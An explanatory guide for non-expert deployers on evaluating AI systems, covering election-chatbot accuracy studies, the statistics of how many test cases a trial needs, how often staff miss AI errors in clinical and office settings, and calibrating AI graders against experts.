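The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on questions that American voters were likely to ask. The researchers took the questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and kept the exact wording (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). Autocomplete is a clever source for any deployer that serves the public, because it shows how people phrase their questions even when the deployer has no records of its own yet.

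In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The researchers separately counted errors that could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step, which came to 5.9%. An election office would care most about these errors. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. When the same questions were asked in Spanish, 32% of the responses were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% in English.

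Part of the research had used Claude's developer interface, which lets software send questions directly to the model instead of through the public website or app. According to McQue, Anthropic, which makes Claude, challenged this method, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the interface with those on the website and found them similar. That comparison was internal, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

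Anthropic's objection was at least plausible. The company had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its own website to improve responses to people who wanted voting advice, and a developer's software does not necessarily use the same instructions. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) described a similar plan for ChatGPT to display information from the nonpartisan group Democracy Works when people in the US ask about voting. Testers had known about this difference for years. The organizers of a 2024 test of five models wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces did not always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites.

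But extra features do not guarantee correct answers. Schaul and Duncan found significant errors in the chatbots' voter guides even though OpenAI and Anthropic had both advertised partnerships to supply trusted election information. A deployer has to test the finished product to find out whether its safeguards work.

The difference between the two routes can also make a system look better than it is. A hospital's vendor might send short, tidy questions straight to the model and get very good answers, while nurses use a version that also has to search through 400 pages of local policy. The simplest precaution is to enter the cases on the screen that staff will use, from an ordinary staff account. At two minutes each, 300 cases would take ten hours. If that is too slow, the vendor can run them in bulk, and staff can repeat some by hand to see whether the answers match.

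Even the right product can change during a trial. This happened in a study of voters' questions described in States United's *AI and Elections*. Around February 2, 2026, Google's AI search began returning lists of links instead of written summaries for some questions. The change affected election questions more than others. Testers should therefore keep a dated copy of every answer as well as its score.

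## How many cases and repeat runs a trial needs

Testing a few hundred cases, the usual number in the Singapore pilot, will probably expose a failure that affects one case in a hundred but miss one that affects one in a thousand. A deployer can work out these odds with a calculator, without any knowledge of AI.

Suppose a system fails on a share p of all cases, and the trial uses n cases picked at random. The chance that any one case goes well is 1 − p. If the cases are independent, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

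1 − (1 − p)^n

With a failure rate of 1%, a trial of 30 cases has a 26% chance of including at least one failure. The chance is 63% with 100 cases and 95% with 300. A trial of 100 cases will contain one failure on average, but some trials of that size will contain two or three, and more than a third will contain none.

### What a clean result rules out

After a trial with no failures, the deployer needs to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual answer is the rate at which a clean trial would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

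p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. After 300 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. After 30 it is about 10%, so a committee that has read thirty good summaries can't rule out that the tool gets nearly one in ten wrong. One failure in 300 cases raises the bound to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

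*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to eight public sets of prompts for testing whether a model produces harmful output. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a failure rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would pass all 313 prompts in one of the sets 73% of the time.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) is a good example of how to report a result with no failures. The researchers had AI models translate written requirements into a language for engineering designs, and an automatic checker sent errors back until the translation conformed to the language. All 604 translations eventually passed, up from 51% at the first attempt. The researchers concluded with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 0.5%,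 not that it was zero, and they limited this claim to the mix of prompts and models they had sampled.

The number n should include only cases in which the failure could have happened. If one letter in ten to the housing office mentions a court or eviction date, only about 30 of 300 letters test whether the program overlooks such dates. If it misses none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate for those letters is about 10%. If a third of the 300 letters are in Somali, the bound for those 100 letters, again with no failures, is about 3%.

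Testing for several failures at once also weakens the guarantee. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that separate 95% bounds do not give 95% confidence in all of them together. With three kinds of failure, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 15%. The standard correction divides the 5% chance of error among the three bounds. To show that each rate is below 1%, the office would then need about 410 clean cases of each kind instead of 300.

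### Reviewers who miss failures

These figures assume that somebody recognizes every failure. If reviewers notice only a share s of them, the chance of catching at least one falls to

1 − (1 − ps)^n

If 1% of cases fail and reviewers notice half of the failures, 300 cases give a 78% chance of catching at least one, compared with 95% if reviewers noticed every failure. The office would need about 600 cases to get back to 95%. The rule of three becomes 3/(ns), where n is the number of cases and s is the share of failures that reviewers notice, so 300 apparently clean cases give an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate instead of 1%. The office can only use this formula if it has some idea of s, which the next section discusses.

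When failures are rare, the chance of catching one depends almost entirely on n multiplied by s, the number of outputs read times the share of failures reviewers notice. Spending twice as long on each of half as many outputs therefore improves that chance only if reviewers then notice more than twice the share of failures. A reviewer who was noticing 20% might manage that, but one who was already noticing half cannot.

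For failures that the output hides, like the false denials in Huyut's simulated bank, s is zero and no number of cases will help.

### Rare failures

Even people who test AI for a living can get this arithmetic wrong. The AI Verify Foundation's report on the Singapore pilot includes a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI. Mohiuddin writes that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes approximately 10,000 prompts. In fact, 10,000 prompts give a 63% chance of seeing such a failure:

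1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 30,000 prompts, and a 99.99% chance takes about 92,000. The figure of 10,000 may be the number of prompts that contain one failure on average. The correction strengthens Mohiuddin's main point that blindly testing huge numbers of prompts is impractical.

A rare failure can still do a lot of harm. If the housing office receives 40,000 letters a year and the program misfiles one urgent letter per thousand received, 40 families a year could miss a deadline or a hearing. A trial of 300 random letters has only a 26% chance of including at least one of these errors. For a 95% chance, staff would have to check about 3,000 letters, which would take 300 hours at six minutes each.

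Developers have the same problem at a larger scale. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) is about systems that should be right 99.999% of the time. Showing this with random cases would take about 300,000 without a failure. The researchers found that language models' failures follow patterns, so their method learns which variations of a problem cause trouble and tests more of those. They tried it on school math problems with three small models. A housing office couldn't run that software, but its staff may already know which letters are confusing.

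### Testing more of the risky cases

Suppose the program misfiles 2% of letters that mention a court or eviction date and makes no serious mistakes on other letters. If one letter in ten mentions such a date, the overall failure rate is 0.2%. A random sample of 300 letters has a 45% chance of including a failure. If the office instead picks 200 letters that mention these dates and 100 that don't, the chance rises to 98% for the same amount of reading. The office first has to find those 200 letters, and a search for the word "court" will miss letters written in Somali.

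The trial's raw failure rate is now misleading. With four failures in 300 letters, it comes to 1.3%, more than six times the true rate. To correct it, the office multiplies the failure rate in each group by that group's share of ordinary mail and adds the results:

(10% × 4/200) + (90% × 0/100) = 0.2%

The corrected figure is right in this case, but it is less certain than it looks. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 100 ordinary letters is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3% among them. Ordinary letters make up 90% of the mail, so this could add 2.7 percentage points to the overall rate. If one of the 100 ordinary letters had failed, the estimate would have been 1.1% instead of 0.2%.

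Researchers with better tools also have trouble measuring rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a method that deliberately makes failures more common, then estimates how often they would normally occur. Checking the same number of randomly chosen outputs usually found no failures. But when the method's sample missed many of the ways a model could fail, one common way of correcting the rate gave estimates far below the true count. It could also give estimates far above the true count when a single rare failure had most of the weight in the calculation.

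Oversampling is therefore much better for finding a failure than for measuring how often it happens. Finding the failure may be enough for a deployer. An office that finds four overlooked eviction dates can reject the program or send all such letters to a person without knowing the precise failure rate.

### Similar cases count for less

The formulas treat every case as a separate chance to fail. Suppose 30 landlords each sent ten of the 300 letters, and each landlord used a single template. A program that misreads one template will probably fail on all ten letters that use it. In the extreme case, the office has in effect tested only 30 cases, and a clean result gives a bound of about 10% instead of 1%.

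Most situations are less extreme, and statisticians use a rough adjustment for them. If cases come in groups of m, and r measures how alike the results within a group are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then n cases are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. For the landlords' letters, an r of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of 158 cases, and an r of 0.5 leaves only 55. A small office won't know r before the trial. Taking one letter per landlord avoids the problem, and so does taking one question per document or one conversation per customer.

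Published results can have the same weakness. The 604 engineering translations appear to be 151 prompts given to each of four models. If the models tend to fail on the same prompts, the true bound is above 0.5% and could be as high as 2%.

### Running the same case again

The AI Verify Foundation reports that testers of three systems in the Singapore pilot had trouble repeating their results because the same input could produce different responses. A trial that runs each case once will record a pass for some cases that the system often gets wrong.

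*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. A stricter score counts a family only if the model answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in all (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). On this score, the same five models averaged 86%.

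The lower score comes only partly from repetition, because a model can also fail a family by getting one of the variants wrong every time. The score is also not an estimate of how often models fail in ordinary work, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on these questions on a single attempt.

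The two scores together also show that the errors are concentrated in certain families of questions. If a model had a 98% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, it would get 16 in a row right only 72% of the time. At 96%, this falls to 52%. All five models did better than that, with the lowest at 80.5%. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the researchers allowed for this in their margins of error by resampling whole families instead of treating the 544 questions as unrelated.

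It matters to a deployer whether a system fails on the same cases every time or occasionally on any case. For example, two letter-sorting programs might each make mistakes 5% of the time. The consistent one always misfiles the same 5% of letters, while the erratic one has a 5% chance of misfiling any letter. If the office runs 300 letters once through each program, it will see about 15 mistakes from either. If it then reruns each program's misfiled letters, the consistent program will misfile all of them again, and the erratic one will probably misfile one at most.

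The office could make the consistent program safer by working out what the 15 letters have in common and sending similar ones to a caseworker. That would not work for the erratic program, because it can make mistakes on any type of letter. The office could catch most of those mistakes by running each letter twice and checking any disagreement by hand, but this would not catch any of the consistent program's mistakes.

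Erratic failures can also make a useless repair look successful. Suppose the office sends the 15 misfiled letters to the vendor, which says it has fixed the problem. If the failures are erratic, about 14 of the letters would be filed correctly on the next run even if the vendor had changed nothing. The office should run each of the 15 letters several times and also try a new set, since the vendor may have fixed only the examples it received.

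One run per case gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, and for that purpose 300 different letters are at least as good as 100 letters run three times each. Repeats are more useful for the few cases where a mistake would be severe. Even ten correct runs of one letter, though, could come from a system that misfiles it a quarter of the time. Testers should start a new conversation for each run, because a chatbot may otherwise copy its earlier answer.

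### Comparing the system with staff

To judge whether a 2% error rate is bad, an office needs to know how often its own staff make the same mistake, and few organizations do. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper about using AI to run exams, reviews research on how unreliable human judgment can be. In one study, 28 graders of computing work shared a marking guide but had almost no agreement, and they were inconsistent when regrading the same work. In a British exam for doctors, differences in how strict the examiners were changed about one pass/fail result in 25. Grading leaves more room for opinion than finding a court date in a letter, so caseworkers may well be more consistent than these graders and examiners.

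The caseworkers' old decisions can't serve as the answer key in such a comparison, because the program would be marked wrong whenever it corrected one of their mistakes. A fairer method is to have two caseworkers sort the same letters separately and ask a third to settle the disagreements without knowing who or what gave each answer. The disagreements also show the minimum error rate for the two caseworkers. If they sort 100 letters as urgent or routine and disagree on ten, at least ten of their 200 decisions were wrong, an average error rate of at least 5%.

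Showing a difference between staff and AI takes more cases than finding a single failure. If staff make mistakes on 2% of letters and the program on 4%, each would need to handle about 1,100 letters for the office to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. With 300 letters each, staff would typically make about 6 mistakes and the program about 12. But if both had the same 3% error rate, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in nearly one trial in five. A trial of a few hundred cases can show that a program is much worse than staff, but not that the two are equally good.

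### Review time

The table shows roughly how many random, independent cases a trial needs for a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. The hours assume an illustrative six minutes of review per case and exclude the time spent collecting cases and agreeing on the right answers.

| True failure rate | Cases if reviewers notice every failure | Review hours | Cases if reviewers notice half | Review hours |
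|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 60 | 6 |
| 5% | 60 | 6 | 120 | 12 |
| 1% | 300 | 30 | 600 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 300 | 6,000 | 600 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 3,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 |

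## Whether staff notice wrong or invented output

Doctors who review AI drafts can miss most of the errors in them. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-written draft replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits fixed the problem. On average, doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one of the 20 fixed all four.

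At least 13 doctors missed each of the four faulty drafts, so one unusually hard draft can't explain this result. Since an average of two-thirds of the doctors missed each draft, none is likely to have been much harder than the rest.

If a clinic's own reviewers also notice only a third of failures, its trial has to be three times as large. The clinic would have to read about 900 replies instead of 300 to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that affects one reply in a hundred.

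The study was a simulation, and doctors might take more care with a real patient. They might also take less care if flawed drafts were rarer than in the study, where more than one in five was flawed, because people may stop looking for errors they seldom find. Every doctor worked from a draft, so the results don't show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made writing their own replies.

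### Automation bias and the type of error

Automation bias is the tendency to trust polished output from a machine and overlook its mistakes. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries of patients' hospital stays in a pilot covering 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, residents (doctors in training) edited the AI's summaries less than those written by doctors, but senior doctors reviewing the notes found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but the residents may also have made fewer edits because the AI's drafts needed less work on grammar and layout.

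Some types of error are much easier to notice than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomized trial from October 2026 in a children's emergency department. The analysis covered 117 children, and an AI model drafted the discharge documents for 58 of them. Doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

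The gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Even with so few errors, the plausible range is about 61% to 93% for the first detection rate and about 13% to 48% for the second. The remaining errors seem to have done little damage. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential, and families understood their instructions about equally well with either kind of document.

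A hospital that tracked only how often doctors changed the drafts would have missed this weakness, because editing 48 of the 58 drafts looks like careful supervision. The combined detection rate of 24 out of 44 would also have been misleading, because it implies that doctors catch about half of every kind of error.

A wrongly expanded abbreviation is probably hard to spot because the result is a real medical term where one belongs. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an evaluation of a tool for African primary care clinics, reports that evaluators found 50 hallucinations in 1,469 responses, 14 of which involved misidentified drugs or misread abbreviations. In one, the tool read "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

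A non-expert organization knows its own shorthand better than the developer does. Staff could list their fifty most common abbreviations and check how the system expands each one in a realistic sentence. This would take an afternoon and wouldn't rely on anyone noticing errors while reading for another purpose.

Reviewers can also remove useful material. JUCM, an urgent care journal, describes a study in which six emergency doctors in South Korea produced discharge notes for 50 cases, first by hand and then by editing AI drafts. The edited notes scored higher than the manual ones for completeness and correctness. But they scored slightly lower for completeness than the unedited drafts (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5). The doctors may have cut details that they thought unnecessary but the scorers wanted.

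Documents written by people are imperfect too. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a test on 1,294 hospital stays, half with a summary drafted by GPT-4o-mini and half with the clinician's original. Twelve doctors judged the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They approved 92% of the AI's summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. This is good evidence that doctors find the AI's summaries acceptable, but weaker evidence that the summaries are accurate, because an error counts against a summary only if the doctor notices it. If the AI's errors are harder to notice than the clinicians', the comparison is biased in the AI's favor.

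### Office workers

Civil servants who used an AI assistant for up to three months often reported no false output. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. The department had 1,000 licenses and asked the people who held them to fill in a diary, which included a question about whether they had encountered "any false or misleading information presented as fact". Of the 300 respondents, 22% said yes, 43% said no, 11% didn't know, 22% left the question blank and 3% had not used Copilot.

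These answers can't show how often Copilot made things up or how often staff noticed. Someone who reported no hallucinations may have used it only to correct grammar and encountered none, or may have used it to summarize research and passed several on to a minister without noticing. In interviews, the department found that people who made limited use of Copilot tended to report few inaccuracies.

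In a hospital trial of software that listens to consultations and drafts notes, 47% of the staff surveyed reported hallucinations, more than twice the share in the department. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* lists invented medications, allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking habits among them. The software may have made more mistakes than Copilot. But clinicians could also check the note against their memory of the conversation they had just had, while a civil servant reading a summary of a report they have never opened has nothing to compare it with.

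The department also ran something closer to a controlled test, observing three staff with Copilot and three without as they analyzed a fictional dataset in Excel and presented the results on a slide. The researchers chose the Copilot users from analysis, finance and delivery roles because they expected people in those roles to know Excel. Assessors who did not know which group had done the work scored it for accuracy from 1 to 5. The Copilot users averaged 1.5 for both the analysis and the slide, while the others averaged 2.7 for the analysis and 5 for the slide.

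The Copilot users could have corrected their work before handing it in, so these scores reflect errors they missed or left alone. Six people are far too few to generalize from, and the two groups may have differed in skill. On another task, three Copilot users summarized a pair of reports more accurately than two people without it, with an average score of 4 against 2.5.

### Why omissions are harder to see

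Omissions are harder to notice than invented facts, because a reader can look up a statement they doubt, but nothing in the text prompts them to check for what is missing. A reader will notice that a summary has left out a penicillin allergy only if they already know about the allergy or read through the whole record, which is the work the hospital bought the software to avoid.

This problem gets worse as the source gets longer. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) evaluated a summary tool built into the patient records of Mount Sinai, a health system in New York. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Some of the other notes were probably repetitive or irrelevant, but a doctor who read only the summary could not tell whether the tool had left out a routine blood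 test or a cancer diagnosis.

There is little direct evidence that people miss omissions more often than other errors. In Biro and colleagues' study, the flawed drafts included both false statements and harmful omissions, and doctors missed the errors in each of the four drafts at about the same rate. But the exchanges were short, so doctors could compare the reply with the whole patient message. Omissions should be harder to notice when the source is a 400-page record.

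Omissions are also common. In the largest published count, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians labeled AI-written medical notes sentence by sentence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the 12,999 labeled sentences had a hallucination rate of 1.47%, and that the omission rate was 3.45%. The clinicians judged 44% of the hallucinations significant, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

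All seven authors list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a London company, and they tested their own system. A vendor has an interest in reporting low error rates, although this one also reported significant hallucinations, which reflect poorly on its product. The figures also combine results from 18 experimental setups that the researchers compared while developing the system. A buyer should therefore not treat 1.47% as a forecast for any product, and could learn more by having its own staff label a few hundred sentences in the same way.

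A rate per sentence also looks much smaller than a rate per document. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), which tested GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits, 42% of the summaries contained a hallucination and 47% left out relevant information. Yet if 1.47% of sentences were hallucinated and the errors were independent, 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one:

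1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 0.36

GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better, but the pattern of its errors could still help reviewers decide where to look. Inaccuracies and hallucinations were most common in the care plan, while omissions were concentrated in the history and physical examination. Most errors had little potential for harm, and reviewers rated only three as possibly causing permanent harm or worse.

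TechTarget describes a more recent pilot at Stanford in which doctors flagged omissions in 25% of AI-written discharge summaries and hallucinations in 2%. These are only the problems doctors noticed, so the true rate of omissions could be considerably higher.

The best way to catch omissions is to list what a summary must contain before anyone reads the AI's version. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians choose the key facts for each case, and the evaluation checks whether the summary includes them. In a housing office, one caseworker could highlight the five most important facts in each letter, and another could check the summary for them. The second caseworker can work through the highlighted facts instead of having to notice unaided that something is missing.

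### Why satisfied users are poor evidence of accuracy

In Biro and colleagues' study, 90% of the 20 doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, even though they had missed errors in them. Unnoticed errors can't lower users' satisfaction, so a tool with well-hidden errors may get better reviews than one with obvious errors. The person who approves a document may also never see the consequences of its errors. If a discharge letter leaves out a blood test, the patient's family doctor has to deal with it weeks later.

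Users know whether a tool is pleasant and feels quick. In the Copilot trial, 72% of respondents were satisfied or very satisfied, but their estimates of the time they saved were less reliable. Staff who kept a task diary estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 0.6 hours on data analysis, after the department adjusted for wasted and unnecessary work. In the small observed test, however, Copilot users took more than four minutes longer on the Excel task than the others. Doctors in the Stanford pilot reported less burnout even though the time they spent had not fallen, which is a real benefit but not evidence that the tool was accurate.

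For about half of the emails and meeting summaries in the diaries, staff also reported spending less time on quality checks than they would have without Copilot. A few interviewees said they might not review output thoroughly if they weren't going to share it.

Survey results depend heavily on the question. At Mount Sinai, 97.8% of clinicians said the summary tool was easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little verification. A hospital that asked only about ease of use would have missed these doubts. They seem justified, because an automated checker flagged 11.79% of the claims in the summaries as hallucinations. The checker's results differed from doctors' judgments on about 3% of claims in a small validation set, so the true rate could be nearer 9%, or higher than 12%.

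Researchers often rely on satisfaction too. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) discusses a *Lancet Digital Health* review of 52 studies of software that drafts notes from consultations. Clinicians were consistently satisfied, but researchers rarely did formal audits of accuracy. When they did check the notes, they found substantial error rates and frequent omissions.

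Feedback buttons have a similar weakness, because a thumbs-down might mean that an AI summary contained an invented diagnosis or that it took too long to appear. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, doctors rated 133 of 208 AI summaries positive and 75 negative. Their comments covered missing and false information, but also length, formatting and slow generation.

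Complaints can also fall without any improvement in the system. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (2025) describes an AI assistant that a European university hospital gave to 28 doctors for a month and then opened to the whole hospital. More than 1,000 people used it over the next five months, but feedback decreased. The researchers concluded that people volunteer fewer reports once a tool becomes routine.

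### Checking each claim against its source

A reviewer who reads a summary from top to bottom mostly judges whether it sounds right. In claim-by-claim checking, the reviewer instead splits the text into single statements, looks for the source passage that supports each one, and marks the statement as supported, contradicted or absent from the source. "Mrs. Ali owes £640 and has a hearing on March 3" contains at least two claims, and a reviewer who remembers the debt might accept the date without checking it.

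The main drawback of checking every claim is the time it takes. The summaries at Mount Sinai averaged about 60 claims each. At 20 seconds per claim, a reviewer would need 20 minutes for one summary and 100 hours for 300. Reading the same 300 normally, at six minutes each, would take 30 hours. Claim-by-claim checking is worth the extra time when ordinary reading would almost never catch an error, or when the organization wants to know how often errors occur. A sensible compromise is to check every claim in 30 summaries and, in the rest, only claims where an error would be dangerous, such as doses and deadlines.

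Software can reduce the work of checking AI output by linking each statement to its source document. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports a small pilot in which doctors used linked summaries of heart failure patients' records. Those who relied on them often finished reviewing the records faster, without becoming less accurate. The pilot doesn't show that links help doctors catch more of the AI's errors. A link also doesn't prove that the source supports the claim, so somebody still has to read the source.

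Even a careful check of this kind can miss errors. The source can be wrong, since patient records contain mistakes. A wrongly expanded abbreviation can also pass, because a reviewer who finds "FGC" in the notes and a plausible expansion in the summary may see no conflict. And a check that starts from the summary cannot find what the summary left out. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the source, with a list of facts that the summary should contain.

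### Planting errors to measure reviewers

An organization can test its reviewers much as Biro and colleagues tested doctors, by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in some of the output. The share that reviewers find is an estimate of their sensitivity, the proportion of real failures they would flag.

Suppose the housing office plants 20 errors among the AI's letter summaries. Its caseworkers find 8 of them, and also 6 real errors that nobody had planted. They found 40% of the planted errors, so if real errors are equally noticeable, the 6 they found are about 40% of the total:

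6 / (8/20) = 15

About nine real errors would still be hidden in the summaries. This estimate is rough, because finding 8 out of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate of about 22% to 61%. That range alone would put the total number of real errors between 10 and 27.

The result depends heavily on which errors the office plants. If the children's emergency department had planted only unsupported statements, its doctors might have scored around 80%, and nobody would have learned that they missed most of the wrong abbreviations. The office should plant several types of error, including omissions, and count each type separately. Obvious mistakes, such as a hearing on February 31, would make the caseworkers look better at catching errors than they are. The most realistic errors to plant are ones the system has already made, copied into other summaries with the details changed.

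Reviewers should have as much time for each document as they will have in daily work. Telling them beforehand that some documents contain planted errors is fairer, but it will probably make them more alert than usual, so their score is likely to be the best the office can expect after launch. The office should also count how many correct statements reviewers flag, because someone who flags every sentence will find every planted error.

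Planted errors must never reach a real patient or tenant. One person should keep a list of them, use copies instead of live records where possible, and confirm at the end that every planted error is gone.

### Using two reviewers to estimate what both missed

A second reviewer will find some of the errors that the first one missed. If each notices a third of the errors, independently of the other, together they will notice 56%:

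1 − (2/3)² ≈ 0.56

That is less than twice as many errors for twice the reading time, so an office with plenty of letters should usually give each reviewer different letters. Double review makes more sense when test cases are scarce, or when the office wants to know how many errors its reviewers miss.

The two reviews have to be independent. If the second caseworker can see the first one's marks, or knows that a respected manager has already approved the summary, they may just agree. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) used a stricter design. Twenty-two senior doctors reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays in duplicate, without knowing whether a doctor or an AI model had written each one.

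An organization can use the overlap between two reviewers' lists of errors to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Each reviewer's list corresponds to one catch, and the errors on both lists correspond to the marked fish caught again.

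Suppose the first caseworker finds 12 errors in a set of summaries and the second finds 10, with 6 errors on both lists:

| | Second caseworker found | Second caseworker missed |
|---|---|---|
| First caseworker found | 6 | 6 |
| First caseworker missed | 4 | ? |

The second caseworker found half of the 12 errors on the first one's list. If they also found half of the errors that the first one missed, the 4 in the bottom row are half of that group, and another 4 remain. The total is then 20, of which the two caseworkers found 16 between them. A formula gives the same total by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap:

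12 × 10 / 6 = 20

With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be from 16, the number of errors already found, to about 25. The caseworkers also have to agree on what counts as an error and whether two marks refer to the same one, because a few mismatches would change the overlap and therefore the estimate.

The method assumes that an error the first caseworker missed is no harder for the second one to find. In practice, both are likely to notice the same obvious errors and overlook the same subtle ones, which makes the estimate too low. If the summaries also contained ten omissions that neither caseworker could notice, their lists would not change, and the formula would still give 20 when the true number was 30.

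The estimate can be wrong even if reviewers sometimes catch the hard errors. If each of two caseworkers has a 90% chance of finding each of ten easy errors and a 10% chance of finding each of twenty hard ones, each will find 11 errors on average, and about 8 will be on both lists. The formula would then give a total of about 15, suggesting that they had missed only one error, when they would have missed about 16.

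The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers concentrate on different things. If one caseworker checks mainly dates and the other mainly sums of money, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will greatly overestimate how many errors remain hidden. Both should check for everything. Different backgrounds still help, because a caseworker who speaks Somali may find mistranslations that a colleague would miss.

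To test whether both caseworkers miss the same kinds of errors, the office can plant a few hard ones before the double review. If both overlook all of them, the estimate of four missed errors is probably too low.

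## Using AI models to grade the output

Checking every claim in a long AI summary can take a person 20 minutes, but another AI model can attempt a similar check in seconds. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge or automated grader. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which a model scored a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while doctors took about ten minutes. Testers used LLM judges for most of the 17 systems in the Singapore pilot.

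Most graders are ordinary language models with written instructions. According to *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), a grader receives the original question, the response, and either a reference answer or a scoring rule, and returns a structured verdict. In the housing office, the grader could receive a tenant's letter, the AI's summary, and the office's rule against invented details, then return a pass or fail with a reason.

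AI graders are less reliable when they can't see the source material. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in records of AI agents working on simulated patient files and had six models look for them. Graders that received only the agent's final answer wrongly flagged 56% of the correct runs and did no better than chance at detecting errors that left the answer unchanged. When they also saw the agent's actions, they wrongly flagged about 40% of correct runs. Adding the patient data the agent had looked up cut this to 7%.

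### Calibrating a grader against experts

To calibrate a grader, an organization compares the grader's verdicts with those of experts on the same outputs. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Mayo Clinic did this for an assistant that answers patients' questions about surgery. Two doctors first asked the assistant 132 made-up questions and classified its answers. The team ran the grader on the same answers, looked at where it disagreed with the doctors, and revised its instructions. They then made no further changes to the instructions and tested the grader on 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients. Two doctors had judged each exchange separately, then settled any disagreements, with a third doctor's help if necessary.

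The doctors found 357 unsatisfactory answers, and the grader flagged 322 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. Of the 928 good answers, it left 878 unflagged. That is a specificity of 95%, the share of sound outputs that a check does not flag. (The paper treats a correct answer as the thing to detect, so it gives the two names the other way round.)

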